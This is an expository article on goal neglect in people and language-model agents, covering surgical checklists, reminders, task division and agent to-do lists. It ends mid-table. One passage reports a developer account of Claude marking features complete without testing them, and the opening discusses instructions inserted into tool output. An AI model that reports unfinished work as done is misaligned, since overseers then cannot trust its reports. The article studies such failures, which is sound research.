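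In one variant of ReIn, a well-timed cue failed in every attempt. Kim and colleagues changed the recovery plan for ambiguous requests so that the inserted thought told the agent to begin its reply with "Sorry for the inconvenience" instead of filing a report with a dedicated tool. An attempt counted as successful only if the agent used the phrase and also met the customer's request. The agent ignored the inserted thought and followed its system prompt. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the order of authority that developers train into models, in which the system prompt ranks highest and tool output, where ReIn places the inserted thought, ranks lowest. A matching tool in the agent's official list seems to have given the thought the authority it otherwise lacked. Bui's preference for user messages may have a similar basis, since a model is more likely to follow a user message than a note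 among its tool results.

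## Checklists and running to-do lists

A checklist combines an external record of what the job requires with the act of checking the work against that record. Either can fail on its own. A clerk may never look at the card beside her keyboard, and even if she reads it every time, she will not copy the finance department if the card omits that step.

With a read-do list, such as a recipe, people read each item and then carry it out, so they see each requirement when it is time to act. With a do-confirm list, they work from habit, then stop and check the list for anything they missed. Because this check comes after the lapse, it helps only if they notice the gap and can still close it. For example, checking whether the finance team was copied on an email is no use after the email has been sent.

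### Three studies of the surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the operating team goes through aloud at three pauses: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. For most items, the team confirms that something that should already have happened has been done. At the second pause, for example, they check that the patient has had antibiotics within the past hour. If not, there is still time to give them.

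In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) compared patients before and after the list was introduced at eight hospitals in eight countries, from Canada to Tanzania. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach and colleagues (2014) did the same for 101 hospitals, using operations from the three months before and the three months after each hospital started using the list. In *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) introduced the list in random order to five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals.

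| Study | Operations | Deaths, before and after | Complications, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals | 7,688 | 1.5%, 0.8% | 11.0%, 7.0% |
| Ontario | about 216,000 | 0.71%, 0.65% (not significant) | 3.86%, 3.82% (not significant) |
| Norway | 4,475 | 1.6%, 1.0% (not significant) | 19.9%, 11.5% |

The studies counted different complications in different patients, so their complication rates are not comparable. The relevant comparison is between the changes in each study, which were far smaller in Ontario than in the others. A lack of data does not explain the difference. The Ontario odds ratio for death was 0.91, with a 95% interval from 0.80 to 1.03, which is consistent with a useful benefit but not with the near-halving in the first study.

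Ontario's patients were at lower risk to begin with, which might explain the small change in deaths. In the four richer hospitals of the first study, the death rate fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, a drop that could be due to chance. But the complication rate in those hospitals fell from 10.3% to 7.1%, so wealth doesn't explain why Ontario saw no change in complications.

In a before-and-after comparison, any other improvement can look like an effect of the list. Haynes and colleagues kept their study under a year to limit this, and found no sign that the mix of patients had changed. The Norwegian trial handles the problem better because the specialties started at different times. Its weaknesses are that the share of orthopaedic operations rose from 33% before the list to 55% after it, and that the analysis treated thousands of operations as independent although only five groups had been randomised.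 The headline figure of 11.5% also covers only operations in which the team used all three parts of the list. When Haugen and colleagues included the other 820 operations, the reduction in complications fell from 8.4 percentage points to 7.5, which is still large.

The hospitals also introduced the checklist in different ways. In the first study, each hospital had a local leader, a report on its own weak points, training and a visit from the investigators. An Ontario hospital that only adopted a form was trying a different remedy.

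### What changed in the operating room

Haynes and colleagues tracked six of the safety steps individually. Teams carried out all six for 34.2% of patients before the list was introduced and for 56.7% afterwards. The list reduced omissions, but teams using it still missed at least one step for more than two in five patients.

Results from individual hospitals make it doubtful that these six steps explain the whole fall in complications. At one hospital, teams did all six for about 94% of patients both before and after, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. At another, no patient got all six in either period, mainly because staff hardly ever made the required airway assessment, yet complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%. Most of that second fall was in wound infections, and the share of patients who got their antibiotics properly had risen from 30% to 96%. Antibiotics are therefore a plausible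 cause at the second hospital but not at the first, where nearly everyone already got them.

Better teamwork might explain the result at the first hospital. The list required team members to introduce themselves and discuss the operation beforehand, which none of the eight hospitals had done as a formal routine. Such a discussion can reveal a problem that isn't on any list. This explanation is still a guess, because Haynes and colleagues could not measure how often these discussions took place.

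Some of the benefit may have nothing to do with memory. Three hospitals began giving antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the ward, where delays were common. Staff also went through the list in front of each other, and people may work more carefully when colleagues are listening, although the presence of a researcher in the room made no difference. As evidence about neglect, the surgical studies therefore test the combined effect of a record, a pause, an audience and some new routines.

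*Evaluation of the Pediatric Regional Anesthesia Time-Out Checklist* (2025) comes closer to testing whether a checklist reduces omissions. In 132 simulated procedures, 22 anaesthetists completed 41% of the safety items before training on a checklist and 78% after it. All but one had at least two years' experience of such procedures, so they probably knew most of the steps already. But the study had no group that trained without the checklist, and the training also told participants which steps the experimenters cared about.

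### Ticks without checks

People can tick off a checklist item without doing the check. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared video of 45 operations in Copenhagen with the patients' electronic records. The local list had 28 items, which a nurse ticked on a computer screen. Teams had completed 89% of the items according to the records, but 47% according to the video.

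Møller and colleagues counted an item only if someone said it aloud at the right time, so the video figure misses anything that a nurse checked silently. Silent checking can't explain the whole gap, because the final pause was recorded in 93% of operations but took place in only 80%. In 31 of the operations, the records had every item of the second pause ticked and nearly every item of the first, as one would expect if someone ticked them all at once. The second pause covered eight items and typically lasted about 40 seconds.

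Staff in Canada described the same habit. In *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues (2014) interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists in 2011, a third of them from Ontario. Many said teams skipped parts of the list, and several said staff marked it complete anyway. One surgeon said nurses tended to do this because a manager would otherwise ask why the operation had gone ahead. Others described colleagues who were out of the room or "just going through the motions", and said they had received little training.

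Ontario's teams may often have ticked items without doing the checks that make a checklist useful. This is a reasonable explanation for the lack of change, but it isn't proven. The people interviewed were the small minority who agreed to take part, and nobody filmed the Ontario operations. Supporters of checklists could also use this explanation to excuse any negative result. To test it, researchers would need to measure checking directly and see whether patients do better where there is more of it.

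### Choosing to write things down

Hospitals give surgeons their checklist, but in daily life people decide for themselves what to write down. Psychologists use the term "intention offloading" for relying on an external reminder to do something later. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) reviews laboratory research on when people choose to do this.

In the usual task, a person drags numbered circles to the bottom of a box in order. Some time before reaching them, the person learns that a few circles must go to a different side. People can remember this or set a reminder by moving the circle next to the correct side straight away, much as they might leave a parcel by the front door. They set more reminders when they have more to remember and when the experimenter interrupts them. They also set more when they have little confidence in their memory, even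 if that confidence is unrelated to how good their memory is.

A later version measures whether people choose well. Each circle remembered unaided earns 10 points, and each circle with a reminder earns fewer. The break-even value of a reminder is

10 × (accuracy from memory ÷ accuracy with reminders).

Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, gave this task to 164 people. In the group without training, accuracy was 65% from memory and 97% with reminders, so the break-even value was about 6.7 points. Participants in this group should have refused reminders worth less than that, but they typically accepted them at about 5.1 points or more. They also underrated their memory, predicting beforehand that they would get only 47% right without reminders.

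A second group first did five practice rounds in which they predicted their score and then saw the real one. The practice cut their excess use of reminders from 1.6 points to 0.8. In a further experiment with 416 people, making predictions without seeing the results did not help.

The excess in these experiments is mild and would rarely matter in an office, where writing a note takes almost no effort. Confidence is more worrying, because people who neglect a rule usually don't expect to. The clerk who can recite the rule about finance has little reason to think she needs a card. Gilbert and colleagues describe an experiment in which older adults overestimated their memory and still did worse than younger adults, although they could set reminders. People who choose their own reminders may therefore leave out the requirements they are most likely to neglect.

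Differences in ability matter less when people use reminders. In work by Ball and colleagues that the review describes, working memory capacity predicted how well people carried out their intentions unaided, but not when they could set reminders. Repeating the goal had a similar effect in the Stroop task.

### What reminders cost unaided memory

Dupre and Ball (2026), in *Let it go*, tested what happens when a trusted reminder disappears. Students sorted strings of letters into words and non-words. When they saw certain words, they also had to press the space bar and type each word's partner, such as MANOR for DUNE. In the first session, some students could see the word pairs on the screen when they needed them. Before the second session, which used new pairs, the experimenters told these students either that the reminders would certainly appear or that they had a 50% chance of appearing.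 Other students had no reminders in either session and weren't told to expect any.

| Promise before the second session | Correct when reminders appeared | Correct when they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 76% | 15% |
| 50% chance | 75% | 21% |
| None | – | 29% |

Students who trusted the reminders completely did worse without them than students who had never expected any. Dupre and Ball call the evidence for this difference modest, because the data were only about three times as likely if the difference was real as if it was not. They have stronger evidence that trust changed what students thought about. When questioned during the waiting period, students who had been told they would definitely get reminders said they were thinking about the word pairs about 15% of the time, compared with about 40% for students who had not been promised any.

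Brain imaging hints that a reminder takes over only part of the work of remembering. Gilbert and colleagues describe a study by Landsiedel and Gilbert of two regions near the front of the brain. One seems to hold the details of an intention, and its response to an intention weakened once people had set a reminder. The other seems to track whether something remains to be done, and its activity did not fall. If so, people who write a list no longer have to remember what is on it, but they still have to remember that there is a list to consult.

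### How an agent keeps a to-do list

Suppose the clerk's firm gives the job of sending quotes to an agent. A running to-do list usually works like this:

1. The model reads the request and writes a list of items, all of them open, into a file or through a special tool.
2. The scaffold saves the list, and a copy stays in the context.
3. The model works on the first item. Every file it opens and every result it gets adds more text after the list.
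4. When the item is finished, the model writes the whole list again with that item ticked. The new copy goes at the end of the context.
5. The model reads the next open item and carries on until there are none.

If each step adds 1,000 tokens and the model rewrites its to-do list every five steps, the original request is 50,000 tokens back after 50 steps, but the latest copy of the list is never more than about 5,000 tokens back.

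The best-known example is the todo.md file of Manus, a general-purpose agent. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025), by one of Manus's makers, says the agent kept rewriting the file so that its goals stayed in the most recent text. *Six Context Engineering Techniques That Make Manus Work in Production* (tianpan.co, 2026) gives the same reason and adds that by step 30 of a 50-step task, the early instructions may have almost no effect on the model.

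As the earlier arithmetic showed, one more copy of an instruction adds little to its share of attention in a long context. If rewriting the list helps, the more likely reason is its position near the end of the context or the work of updating it. Unlike pasting in the original request, writing an up-to-date list requires the model to determine which items are finished and which comes next.

A drawback of the list is that the model has to keep rewriting it. Lance Martin, an engineer who took part in a webinar with Ji, reported in *Context Engineering in Manus* (2025) that roughly a third of the agent's actions had gone into updating the list, and that Manus had since moved planning to a separate agent. A second post titled *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (2025) also describes changes to the agent's software within months of Ji's account. None of these accounts gives success rates for the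 same agent with and without its list, so they show that experienced engineers found the list useful for a time, but not how much it helped.

A to-do list can also lose the rule it should protect. Most such lists contain steps, such as finding the price, writing the email and sending it. The rule about copying finance on the email is a condition on one of these steps, and a model that summarises the request may leave it out. Each rewrite of the list then repeats the incomplete version, while the full request moves further back in the context. A scaffold can reduce this risk by putting the requirements, word for word, in a separate part of the list that the model can tick off but not edit.

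### Checking finished work against the list

A to-do list that guides an agent through its work is a read-do list. A model can also use a do-confirm list, by checking its draft against the requirements. Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues tested this in *TICKing All the Boxes* (2024). A model turned each instruction into yes-or-no questions, answered them about its own draft, and used the answers to revise it. This raised scores on a set of reasoning tasks by 7.8 points.

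Cook and colleagues also had models use such questions to judge other models' answers. Their verdicts matched human preferences exactly 52.2% of the time, up from 46.4% when they gave an overall score directly. The questions improved the judging but left a lot of disagreement. (Some of it is no fault of the models, since people also disagree with each other.)

Models also tick items without doing them. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes a scaffold for building web applications over many sessions. The first session listed more than 200 features, all marked as failing, and later sessions worked through them. Claude tended to mark features as complete without testing them properly. It did better with explicit instructions and a tool for operating the application in a browser, as a user would. This is a developer's account and gives no rates, but the failure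 resembles what the cameras recorded in Copenhagen. The causes may differ, since the Canadian nurses had a manager to satisfy, whereas a model may write a tick simply because one usually follows a long piece of work.

The scaffold can enforce some checking. In Bui's OpenDev, for example, the reminder about open items catches an item the model has left unticked but not one it has ticked wrongly. Catching a wrongly ticked item requires checking the work itself, which a program can do for a copied address or a word limit but not for a polite tone.

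A useful check has to find the passage in the draft where a requirement applies and compare the two. Kruthof's experiment showed that a model's ability to state the requirement isn't enough.

### Eight requirements, with and without a final check

Suppose each quote that the agent sends has eight requirements. It must:

- use the customer's correct name
- give the price in pounds
- show the tax separately
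- include a delivery date
- state how long the offer lasts
- attach the terms
- stay under 200 words
- copy finance

If the agent misses each of the eight requirements 10% of the time, and the misses are independent, the chance that an email meets all eight is 0.9⁸, or 43%. More than half of the agent's emails would therefore be faulty.

If the agent then runs a final check that catches 70% of misses, and corrects every miss it catches, the chance that a given requirement is still unmet falls to 0.10 × 0.30, or 3%. The chance of a faultless email rises to 0.97⁸, or 78%.

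The other rows of the table change one assumption at a time. These rates are invented for illustration.

| Final check | Each requirement unmet | All eight met |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 43% |
| Catches 70% of misses | 3% | 78% |
| Same, but the agent ticks half the items without looking | 6.5% | 58% |
| Same as the second row, but the agent also spoils some good work | 5.25% | 65% |
| Same as the second row, but the list leaves out finance | 3%, and 10% for finance | 73% |

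In the third row, the agent ticks every item on the list for each email but examines only half of them, so the check catches only 35% of misses and more than half of the benefit disappears. In the fourth row, the agent wrongly flags 5% of the requirements it has met and breaks half of those while trying to fix them. Because it meets most requirements the first time, even a low rate of false alarms does noticeable damage.

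Running the same check twice helps less if both passes fail for the same reason. If the second pass caught 70% of what the first had missed, 93% of emails would be faultless, but that assumes the two passes fail for unrelated reasons. An agent that believes "copy finance" means mentioning the finance team in the email will tick that item both times. A second check adds most when it works differently from the first, for example when a program reads the address line.

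## Dividing a task into parts for people

The clerk could write all her quotes in the morning and fill in all the address lines after lunch, when copying finance is the only rule she has to think about. The rules would be the same, and she could already recite the one about finance, so it isn't obvious why this should help. The best-developed explanation comes from experiments in which telling people about a rule they would never need made them neglect another rule more often.

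### A rule nobody needed

In 2008 Duncan and colleagues published an experiment with pairs of digits, most of them surrounded by coloured shapes. *Goal neglect and knowledge chunking in the construction of novel behaviour* (Bhandari and Duncan, 2014) describes the rules. If the two shapes matched in colour or outline but not both, the person pressed a key on the side of the larger digit. If they matched in both or neither, the person did nothing.

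One group learned only these rules. Another group also learned and practised adding up digits that had no shapes around them and saying the answer. The experimenters then told this group that no such digits would appear in the test, and none did. Both groups therefore did the same task, but people who had learned the extra rule were much more likely to neglect one of the other rules. They often pressed a key when the shapes matched in both colour and outline, as if two matches were the same as one. Many could still state the rule correctly afterwards.

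Another of the 2008 experiments used two versions of the letter-monitoring task, one with letters to read out and one with numbers to add. People who heard the rules for both versions at the start neglected the plus or minus sign more often than people who heard each set of rules just before using it. Giving people their instructions in parts may therefore be an easy way to reduce neglect, although some of the benefit may come from having heard the rules more recently.

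The digit experiment has a similar weakness. The group with the extra rule had also practised adding, so it differed slightly in recent practice as well as in the number of rules. The effect does seem repeatable. Biondo (2017), in *Characterising goal neglect by investigating the effects of complexity and task structure*, a doctoral thesis that Duncan supervised, reports that other researchers found it in children.

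Duncan and colleagues explained these results with the task model, the limited mental structure that people build as they listen to instructions. Each new rule competes with the others for a place in it, and a weakly represented rule may not affect what the person does. Telling people afterwards that they won't need one of the rules doesn't help, because they have already built the structure.

The task model can't be ordinary short-term memory, because it has to hold a whole set of rules that took some time to explain, and it apparently keeps a rule that the person knows is useless. In the 2012 study of 88 adults, Duncan and colleagues found that fluid intelligence was more closely related to success with task rules than to scores on standard memory tests, such as repeating a string of digits.

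It is harder to explain how someone can lose a rule from the task model and still recite it when asked. The rule must remain somewhere else, in a form that lets the person talk about it but doesn't guide their actions. There is little in the 2008 account about how a rule gets from one form to the other.

### Moving rules from one part to another

Bhandari and Duncan asked whether the total number of rules matters or only the number that belong together. Each of their tasks combined two smaller ones, which they called sub-tasks. In one task, some screens showed vehicles and others showed books, in random order.

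In the simple form of the vehicle sub-task, the screen showed a motorbike with a capital letter and a lower-case letter underneath. People had to touch the lower-case letter or, if it had a dot beneath it, the dot. The dot appeared there on a quarter of the trials, which Bhandari and Duncan called critical trials.

In the complex form, the screen showed four pictures, two on each side. A minus sign in the centre meant people should look left, and a plus sign meant right. On that side they had to pick the motorbike and ignore the car, then choose between letter and dot as before. The extra rules determined which picture to use but did not affect what to touch below it. Bhandari and Duncan scored the choice between letter and dot separately, so a person could pick the wrong picture and still get this choice right.

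They ran two experiments with a total of 80 adults aged 38 to 69. Everyone did four tasks, covering every combination of simple and complex sub-tasks. Before each task, the experimenter asked about every rule (three for a simple sub-task, five for a complex one) and repeated the questions until all the answers were right.

If the total load causes neglect, two extra rules should do the same harm in either sub-task. The tasks that paired a simple sub-task with a complex one test this most clearly, because people had eight rules to learn whichever sub-task they were doing. The table combines both experiments. A major failure means getting half or fewer of the trials of that kind right in a sub-task.

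| Measure | Simple sub-task, other one complex | Complex sub-task, other one simple |
|---|---|---|
| Critical trials correct | 92.4% | 82.8% |
| Ordinary trials correct | 95.1% | 91.7% |
| Rate of major failure, critical trials | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Rate of major failure, ordinary trials | 0.01 | 0.04 |

On critical trials, major failures were about four times as common when the two extra rules belonged to the same sub-task as when they belonged to the other one. The differences on ordinary trials were in the same direction but were not statistically reliable. People chose the correct side and the correct picture about 98% of the time, so the extra rules were not especially hard.

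A memory store that simply fills up can't easily explain this, because the same people had learned the same eight rules in both columns. The size of each part seems to matter more than the size of the whole, though Bhandari and Duncan found that extra rules in the other sub-task slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary trials. Those extra rules had no reliable effect on critical trials.

Moving two rules from the vehicles to the books reduces neglect in the vehicle sub-task but increases it in the book sub-task, which then has five rules. Reducing neglect overall would require splitting the five-rule sub-task itself, which Bhandari and Duncan did not try. One way might be to have people mark the right picture on every screen before they choose any letters.

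Only 17 of the 78 major failures on critical trials across the two experiments were neglect in the strict sense, where people mostly treated the exception as an ordinary trial. In 25, they mostly noticed the exception but confused the rules, giving a response that belonged to the other sub-task or to an earlier task. In 32, the errors matched a rule that the person also misremembered when questioned at the end. Bhandari and Duncan left out cases of faulty recall when they compared accuracy, so forgetting that showed up in the final questions doesn't explain the difference between the sub-tasks.

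### Attentional episodes

Bhandari and Duncan propose that people carry out a complex task as a series of attentional episodes, each using only what one part of the task needs. Someone driving to work first finds the car keys, then leaves the house and locks the door, then walks to the car. While looking for the keys, they don't need what they know about the door.

In the vehicle sub-task, a person who has found the right motorbike needs only the letters, the dot and the rule that connects them. The person has already used the rule about plus and minus. If they can't set it aside, they have to find the dot rule among several others that are just as active, and may pick the wrong one or fall back on the usual response.

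The rules for books are easier to set aside, because a picture of a motorbike brings the vehicle rules to mind and has nothing to do with books. People may also learn which rules follow each other. On a complex vehicle screen, the plus or minus sign always comes before the choice between the motorbike and the car, and never before the choice between open and closed books. These links group the rules within each sub-task, which helps a person keep the two sub-tasks separate but makes either one harder to divide further.

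On this account, the person still has the neglected rule in memory but fails to retrieve it when it applies. This explains fairly well why people can state the rule after the test, since a question about the dot is a more direct cue for the dot rule than anything on a crowded screen.

Brain recordings give this version some support. In *Neural representation of newly instructed rule identities during early implementation trials*, the researchers expected complex instructions to cause errors by weakening the activity patterns in the prefrontal cortex that distinguish one rule from another. People made more errors with complex instructions, but the patterns were no weaker and, if anything, slightly stronger. The researchers suggest that people retrieved the right rule but failed to carry it out. They proposed this explanation only after their first one had failed, and the measure may not have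 been sensitive enough to detect a difference.

### Regrouping the instructions

If people neglect rules because they can't separate them, better-organised instructions might help. Bhandari and Duncan tested this in their second experiment. Half of the 48 participants heard all the rules for one sub-task, then all the rules for the other. The rest heard the rules interleaved by step: how to choose a picture for vehicles and for books, then how to choose a box for each, then how to respond.

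The order made no reliable difference. Both groups did worse on critical trials when the sub-task containing those trials was complex, and extra rules in the other sub-task had little effect on either group. With 24 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but there was no sign of a large one.

The participants may have undone the interleaving themselves, since many in the interleaved group quickly rearranged the rules by sub-task when they repeated them. The pictures made the right grouping obvious, so people hardly needed it in the instructions. Grouping might matter more in a job whose parts look alike, such as two kinds of quote that the clerk writes on the same form. For the tasks in this experiment, though, the structure of the work seems to have mattered more than the structure of the briefing, and a manager who only adds headings to the clerk's instructions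 leaves the work itself undivided.

### How the wrong behaviour settles

Bhandari and Duncan also looked at how major failures developed from trial to trial. At first, people responded correctly about 40% of the time and made what would become their usual mistake about equally often. Over roughly the first ten trials, correct responses fell almost to zero and the mistake became nearly universal. People also got faster as they settled into the mistake.

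People don't appear to have lost the rule while listening to the instructions, because then they should have been wrong from the first trial. But this evidence is weaker than it seems, since someone who had no idea what to do might also touch the right place fairly often. The average fell gradually, but each person could still have switched to the mistake all at once, with different people switching at different times.

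Bhandari and Duncan also counted critical trials separately. Each sub-task had only one in the practice round and two in each block of 16 trials, so by the tenth, a person had done about 80 trials of the whole task. There may therefore be a fair amount of time to step in before someone forms the wrong habit for a rare exception. But ordinary trials came up three times as often, and the first ten were over before the end of the first block.

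These results suggest that dividing the work should help most at the beginning. A trainer might have a new clerk do only address lines for a morning before adding anything else. Dividing the job after the habit has settled may help less, because the clerk no longer looks for the rule. A settled habit can still change, though. In the letter-monitoring task, error feedback eventually worked even for people who had neglected the sign through two blocks.

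### Problems drawn in separate parts

The most direct test of dividing a problem uses puzzles that measure fluid intelligence. In a matrix problem, a person sees a grid of figures with one missing. With a two-by-two grid, they have to work out how the first figure in the top row changes into the second, then make the same change to the figure in the bottom row. This is easy if the only change is a black square turning white, but harder if three things change at once.

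In 2017 Duncan and colleagues redesigned these problems so that almost the only difficulty left was dividing them into parts. *Cognitive segmentation and fluid reasoning in childhood* (O'Brien, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. Each figure had three features attached to a small central shape. People drew the missing figure in a box instead of choosing it from several options, so they could work out one feature, draw it and forget about it before starting on the next. In one experiment they also had no time limit.

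Adults did ten of these problems in a combined layout, with all three features in one grid, and ten others in a separated layout, with each feature in its own grid. Adults with low fluid intelligence did badly on the combined problems, even though they had little to remember and, in one experiment, no need to hurry. Most of their errors disappeared in the separated layout. *Cognitive segmentation and fluid intelligence*, a summary from the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, which ran the study, adds that scores on the redesigned test correlated strongly with Culture Fair scores.

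These adults could evidently solve each part, so they must have failed the combined problems for some other reason. Duncan and colleagues concluded that people with low fluid intelligence have trouble splitting a whole into parts they can attend to one at a time. This would also explain why fluid intelligence predicts neglect, since a person with a list of rules faces much the same problem.

The separated layout also showed people that there were three features and which piece of one figure corresponded to which piece of the next. In the combined layout, they had to discover this for themselves. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from this information rather than from having less to attend to at once.

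O'Brien and colleagues repeated the experiment with 115 children aged six to ten at four Irish primary schools. The children also did better with the separated layout, even though the experimenters had first worked through examples with them one feature at a time, which amounts to a short lesson in dividing the problem. Low-scoring adults had gained more than other adults, but children with lower fluid intelligence did not gain more than other children, nor did younger children gain more than older ones. One possible reason is that high-scoring adults make few errors on the combined problems and so have little room to improve, whereas most children have plenty.

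The studies show that people can fail at a whole task even when they can manage every part, and that dividing the task for them can remove most of the difficulty. Neither study is about neglect as such, since no participant ignored a rule they had been given. The experimenters divided the task in both studies, whereas Goal Management Training tries to teach people to divide tasks themselves. This may be hardest for the people who most need tasks divided.

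The separated problems also differed from most real work in that a person could solve each grid without thinking about the others. If the clerk has to copy finance only when the discount is over 10%, she needs a fact from the morning's work to do the afternoon's. Dividing her job then requires her to carry that fact across, and she could neglect to do that too.

### Whether pace matters

The 2008 experiments also suggested that neglect doesn't depend on how much people have to do at once. Making one component of a task more demanding did not lead people to neglect another. Neglect depended instead on how much they had learned beforehand. Iveson, Della Sala and colleagues found almost the opposite in *Goal neglect, fluid intelligence and processing speed* (2017).

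Their first three experiments used the letter-monitoring task with 243 people, aged either 18 to 35 or 60 and over. Some got the usual three rules and others got one or two more, such as ignoring lower-case letters or ignoring anything in red. People had to use the extra rules in only one of the experiments. Neither younger nor older adults neglected the plus or minus sign more often when they had more rules.

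In a fourth experiment, Iveson and colleagues shortened the gap between pairs of characters from 200 to 160 milliseconds, so a new pair appeared every 360 milliseconds instead of every 400. Older adults neglected the sign considerably more than before (*d* = 0.73), while younger adults neglected it no more than before. The researchers concluded that people need time to start using a rule, and that slower people may not have enough time in a fast task.

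Iveson and colleagues did not randomise the comparison. They tested the 22 older adults in the faster condition separately and compared them with 24 from the first experiment. The faster group was nearly six years older on average, and age had predicted neglect in the earlier experiments. The two groups had similar reaction times and Culture Fair scores, which makes age a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. The theory also predicts that a faster pace will do most harm to people with slow reactions, and there was no reliable sign of that.

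Time pressure can't be necessary for neglect, because Bhandari and Duncan's participants had up to 20 seconds for each response and usually took between two and six. Bhandari and Duncan also tested whether momentary demands caused the errors. In half of the blocks, they showed some screens from a complex sub-task in the simple form, with just one picture. If the extra steps had caused the errors, people should have done better on these screens.

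They did slightly better on critical trials, by 2.6 points in the first experiment and 1.8 in the second, but neither gain was reliable alone. Pooling the two gives a gain of about 2.1 points with a standard error of about 1, so momentary demands may have had a small effect. The check is also limited because about three quarters of the screens in a complex sub-task still had all four pictures. People therefore formed their habits mostly under the full demands and may have carried them over to the simpler screens.

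These results are hard to fit into one account. Bhandari and Duncan found that extra rules do harm when they belong to the same part of a task. Iveson and colleagues added rules to the same part and saw no harm, while in the 2008 experiments, adding what looks like a separate part did harm.

Iveson and colleagues suggest that rules interfere when they overlap. Digits with and without shapes look similar but require different responses, so their rules compete. A rule about lower-case letters doesn't compete with the meaning of a plus sign. This fits the 2008 results and their own, and it explains why vehicles and books hardly affected each other. But the rule about picking the motorbike doesn't obviously compete with the rule about the dot, and adding it still did harm. Perhaps this was because people had to carry out that rule on most of the complex screens, whereas many of Iveson's participants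 never used their extra rules. If so, momentary demands matter more than Bhandari and Duncan allow.

Biondo found that making a task more complex did not generally increase neglect unless the added difficulty was closely tied to the event that should have triggered the rule. The faster letter task adds this kind of difficulty because it leaves less time immediately after the sign. Biondo also found that neglect early in a task looked more like a faulty task model, while later neglect looked more like a failure to keep watching for the right moment. Dividing a task may therefore help more with early neglect, and a well-timed cue may help more with later neglect.

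The disagreement also affects how to interpret the link between fluid intelligence and neglect. Among Iveson's older adults, Culture Fair scores no longer reliably correlated with neglect after the analysis controlled for reaction times (−.10), but slow reactions still predicted neglect after it controlled for Culture Fair scores (.33). In younger adults, fluid intelligence was the better predictor, though only weakly. Some of what looks like trouble with dividing a task may therefore be slowness, at least in older people. Which explanation is right may not matter much for the clerk, since doing the address lines separately gives her fewer rules to choose from and more time to apply them.

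### Using rules one at a time

Dividing a task over time may not be enough if people still have all the rules in mind. In *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* (Tschentscher, Mitchell and Duncan, 2017), people looked for targets under several independent rules, but only one rule applied during each stretch of the task. People with lower fluid intelligence still did worse when there were more rules in total. Frontal and parietal regions that respond to many kinds of difficult task also responded less to the events that mattered for the current rule.

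This fits the idea that people with low fluid intelligence have trouble focusing on one part, but it fits less well with the finding that rules in a separate part do little harm. Vehicles and books may have been easier to keep apart because they looked different. A later study, *Spatio-Temporal Brain Dynamic Differences in Fluid Intelligence*, used scalp electrodes to find when the difference arises. People learned two or four rules and followed one at a time. Those with high fluid intelligence showed stronger activity in parietal regions from about 200 milliseconds after a stimulus appeared, which suggests that they focused on the relevant information almost at once. Neither study shows that the weaker brain response caused the errors.

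People also divide long tasks into parts without being told to. In *Chunking of Control* (2023), Farooqui, Gezici and Manly gave people runs of eight or more demanding trials, such as choosing the smaller of two numbers or the one in smaller print, depending on the colour of the border. Each trial was independent, so there was no list to remember. People tend to respond slowly when they start a new unit of work, and signs of such starts also appeared partway through the runs. The units were shorter when the trials were harder.

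A limit on how many rules people can store would not produce this pattern, because people had nothing to store from one trial to the next. Farooqui and colleagues argue that people set up a mental programme for each unit, and that a longer or more demanding stretch needs a programme too large to maintain. They measured the length of these units, not how often people dropped a rule, so the link with neglect is indirect. But if they are right, the best size for each part depends on the job. The clerk might manage twenty routine address lines in one go, but need to stop after three if each requires working out who may see the price.

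## Dividing a task into parts for language models

When a model does a job in parts, its risk of neglecting a rule may depend on what else is in its context during each part. Suppose the firm's agent has to write a quote and then fill in the address line. There are three ways to divide this:

- Within one answer, the model writes the quote and then the address line, perhaps after listing the two parts.
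- Over successive turns, the scaffold asks for the quote, then sends a second message asking for the address line.
- With a fresh call, the scaffold starts a new context that holds only the finished quote and the rule about copying finance.

In the first two cases, the price list, the customer's messages and the discount are still in the context when the model reaches the address line. A separate turn may help by putting the request at the end of the context, but only the fresh call removes the competing text. In Bui's OpenDev, for example, the main agent can pass a job to a subagent, which is a second agent with its own system prompt, a limited set of tools and an empty message history.

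Prompting a model to divide a problem goes back at least to *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). The model breaks a problem into simpler ones, then solves them in order, using the earlier answers in the later ones. This worked much better than ordinary prompting or asking for step-by-step reasoning, and it let models solve problems harder than the examples in the prompt. But those models had failed because they couldn't work out the answer, and a model that neglects a rule about the address line has no difficult answer to work out.

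Planning first seems to do little to help models follow rules. Vasileva told three models to plan how they would meet a set of rules before writing, and found no consistent difference from a prompt of the same length that didn't ask for a plan. GPT-5.5 began to fail more than half the time at sets of eight rules without planning, and at sets of seven with it. Two of the models wrote a plan every time they were told to, so at least those two weren't ignoring the request.

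### One chance of error per step

As with the eight requirements of a quote, a model that gets each of *n* independent steps right with probability *p* gets them all right with probability *p*ⁿ. If the agent fills in 100 address lines and gets each one right 99% of the time, the chance that all 100 are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

By the same formula, a model can finish a job of ln *s* / ln *p* steps with probability *s*. For an even chance of success, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9%. An improvement too small to notice on a single address line therefore lets the model finish a job ten times as long with the same chance of success.

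Dividing the task helps if fresh calls are more accurate or if the scaffold catches errors between steps. Otherwise, 100 fresh calls have the same 37% chance of making no errors. The table compares some approaches for an agent that makes an error on 1% of steps.

| Method | Chance that a step is wrong | Chance that all 100 are right |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at each step | 1% | 37% |
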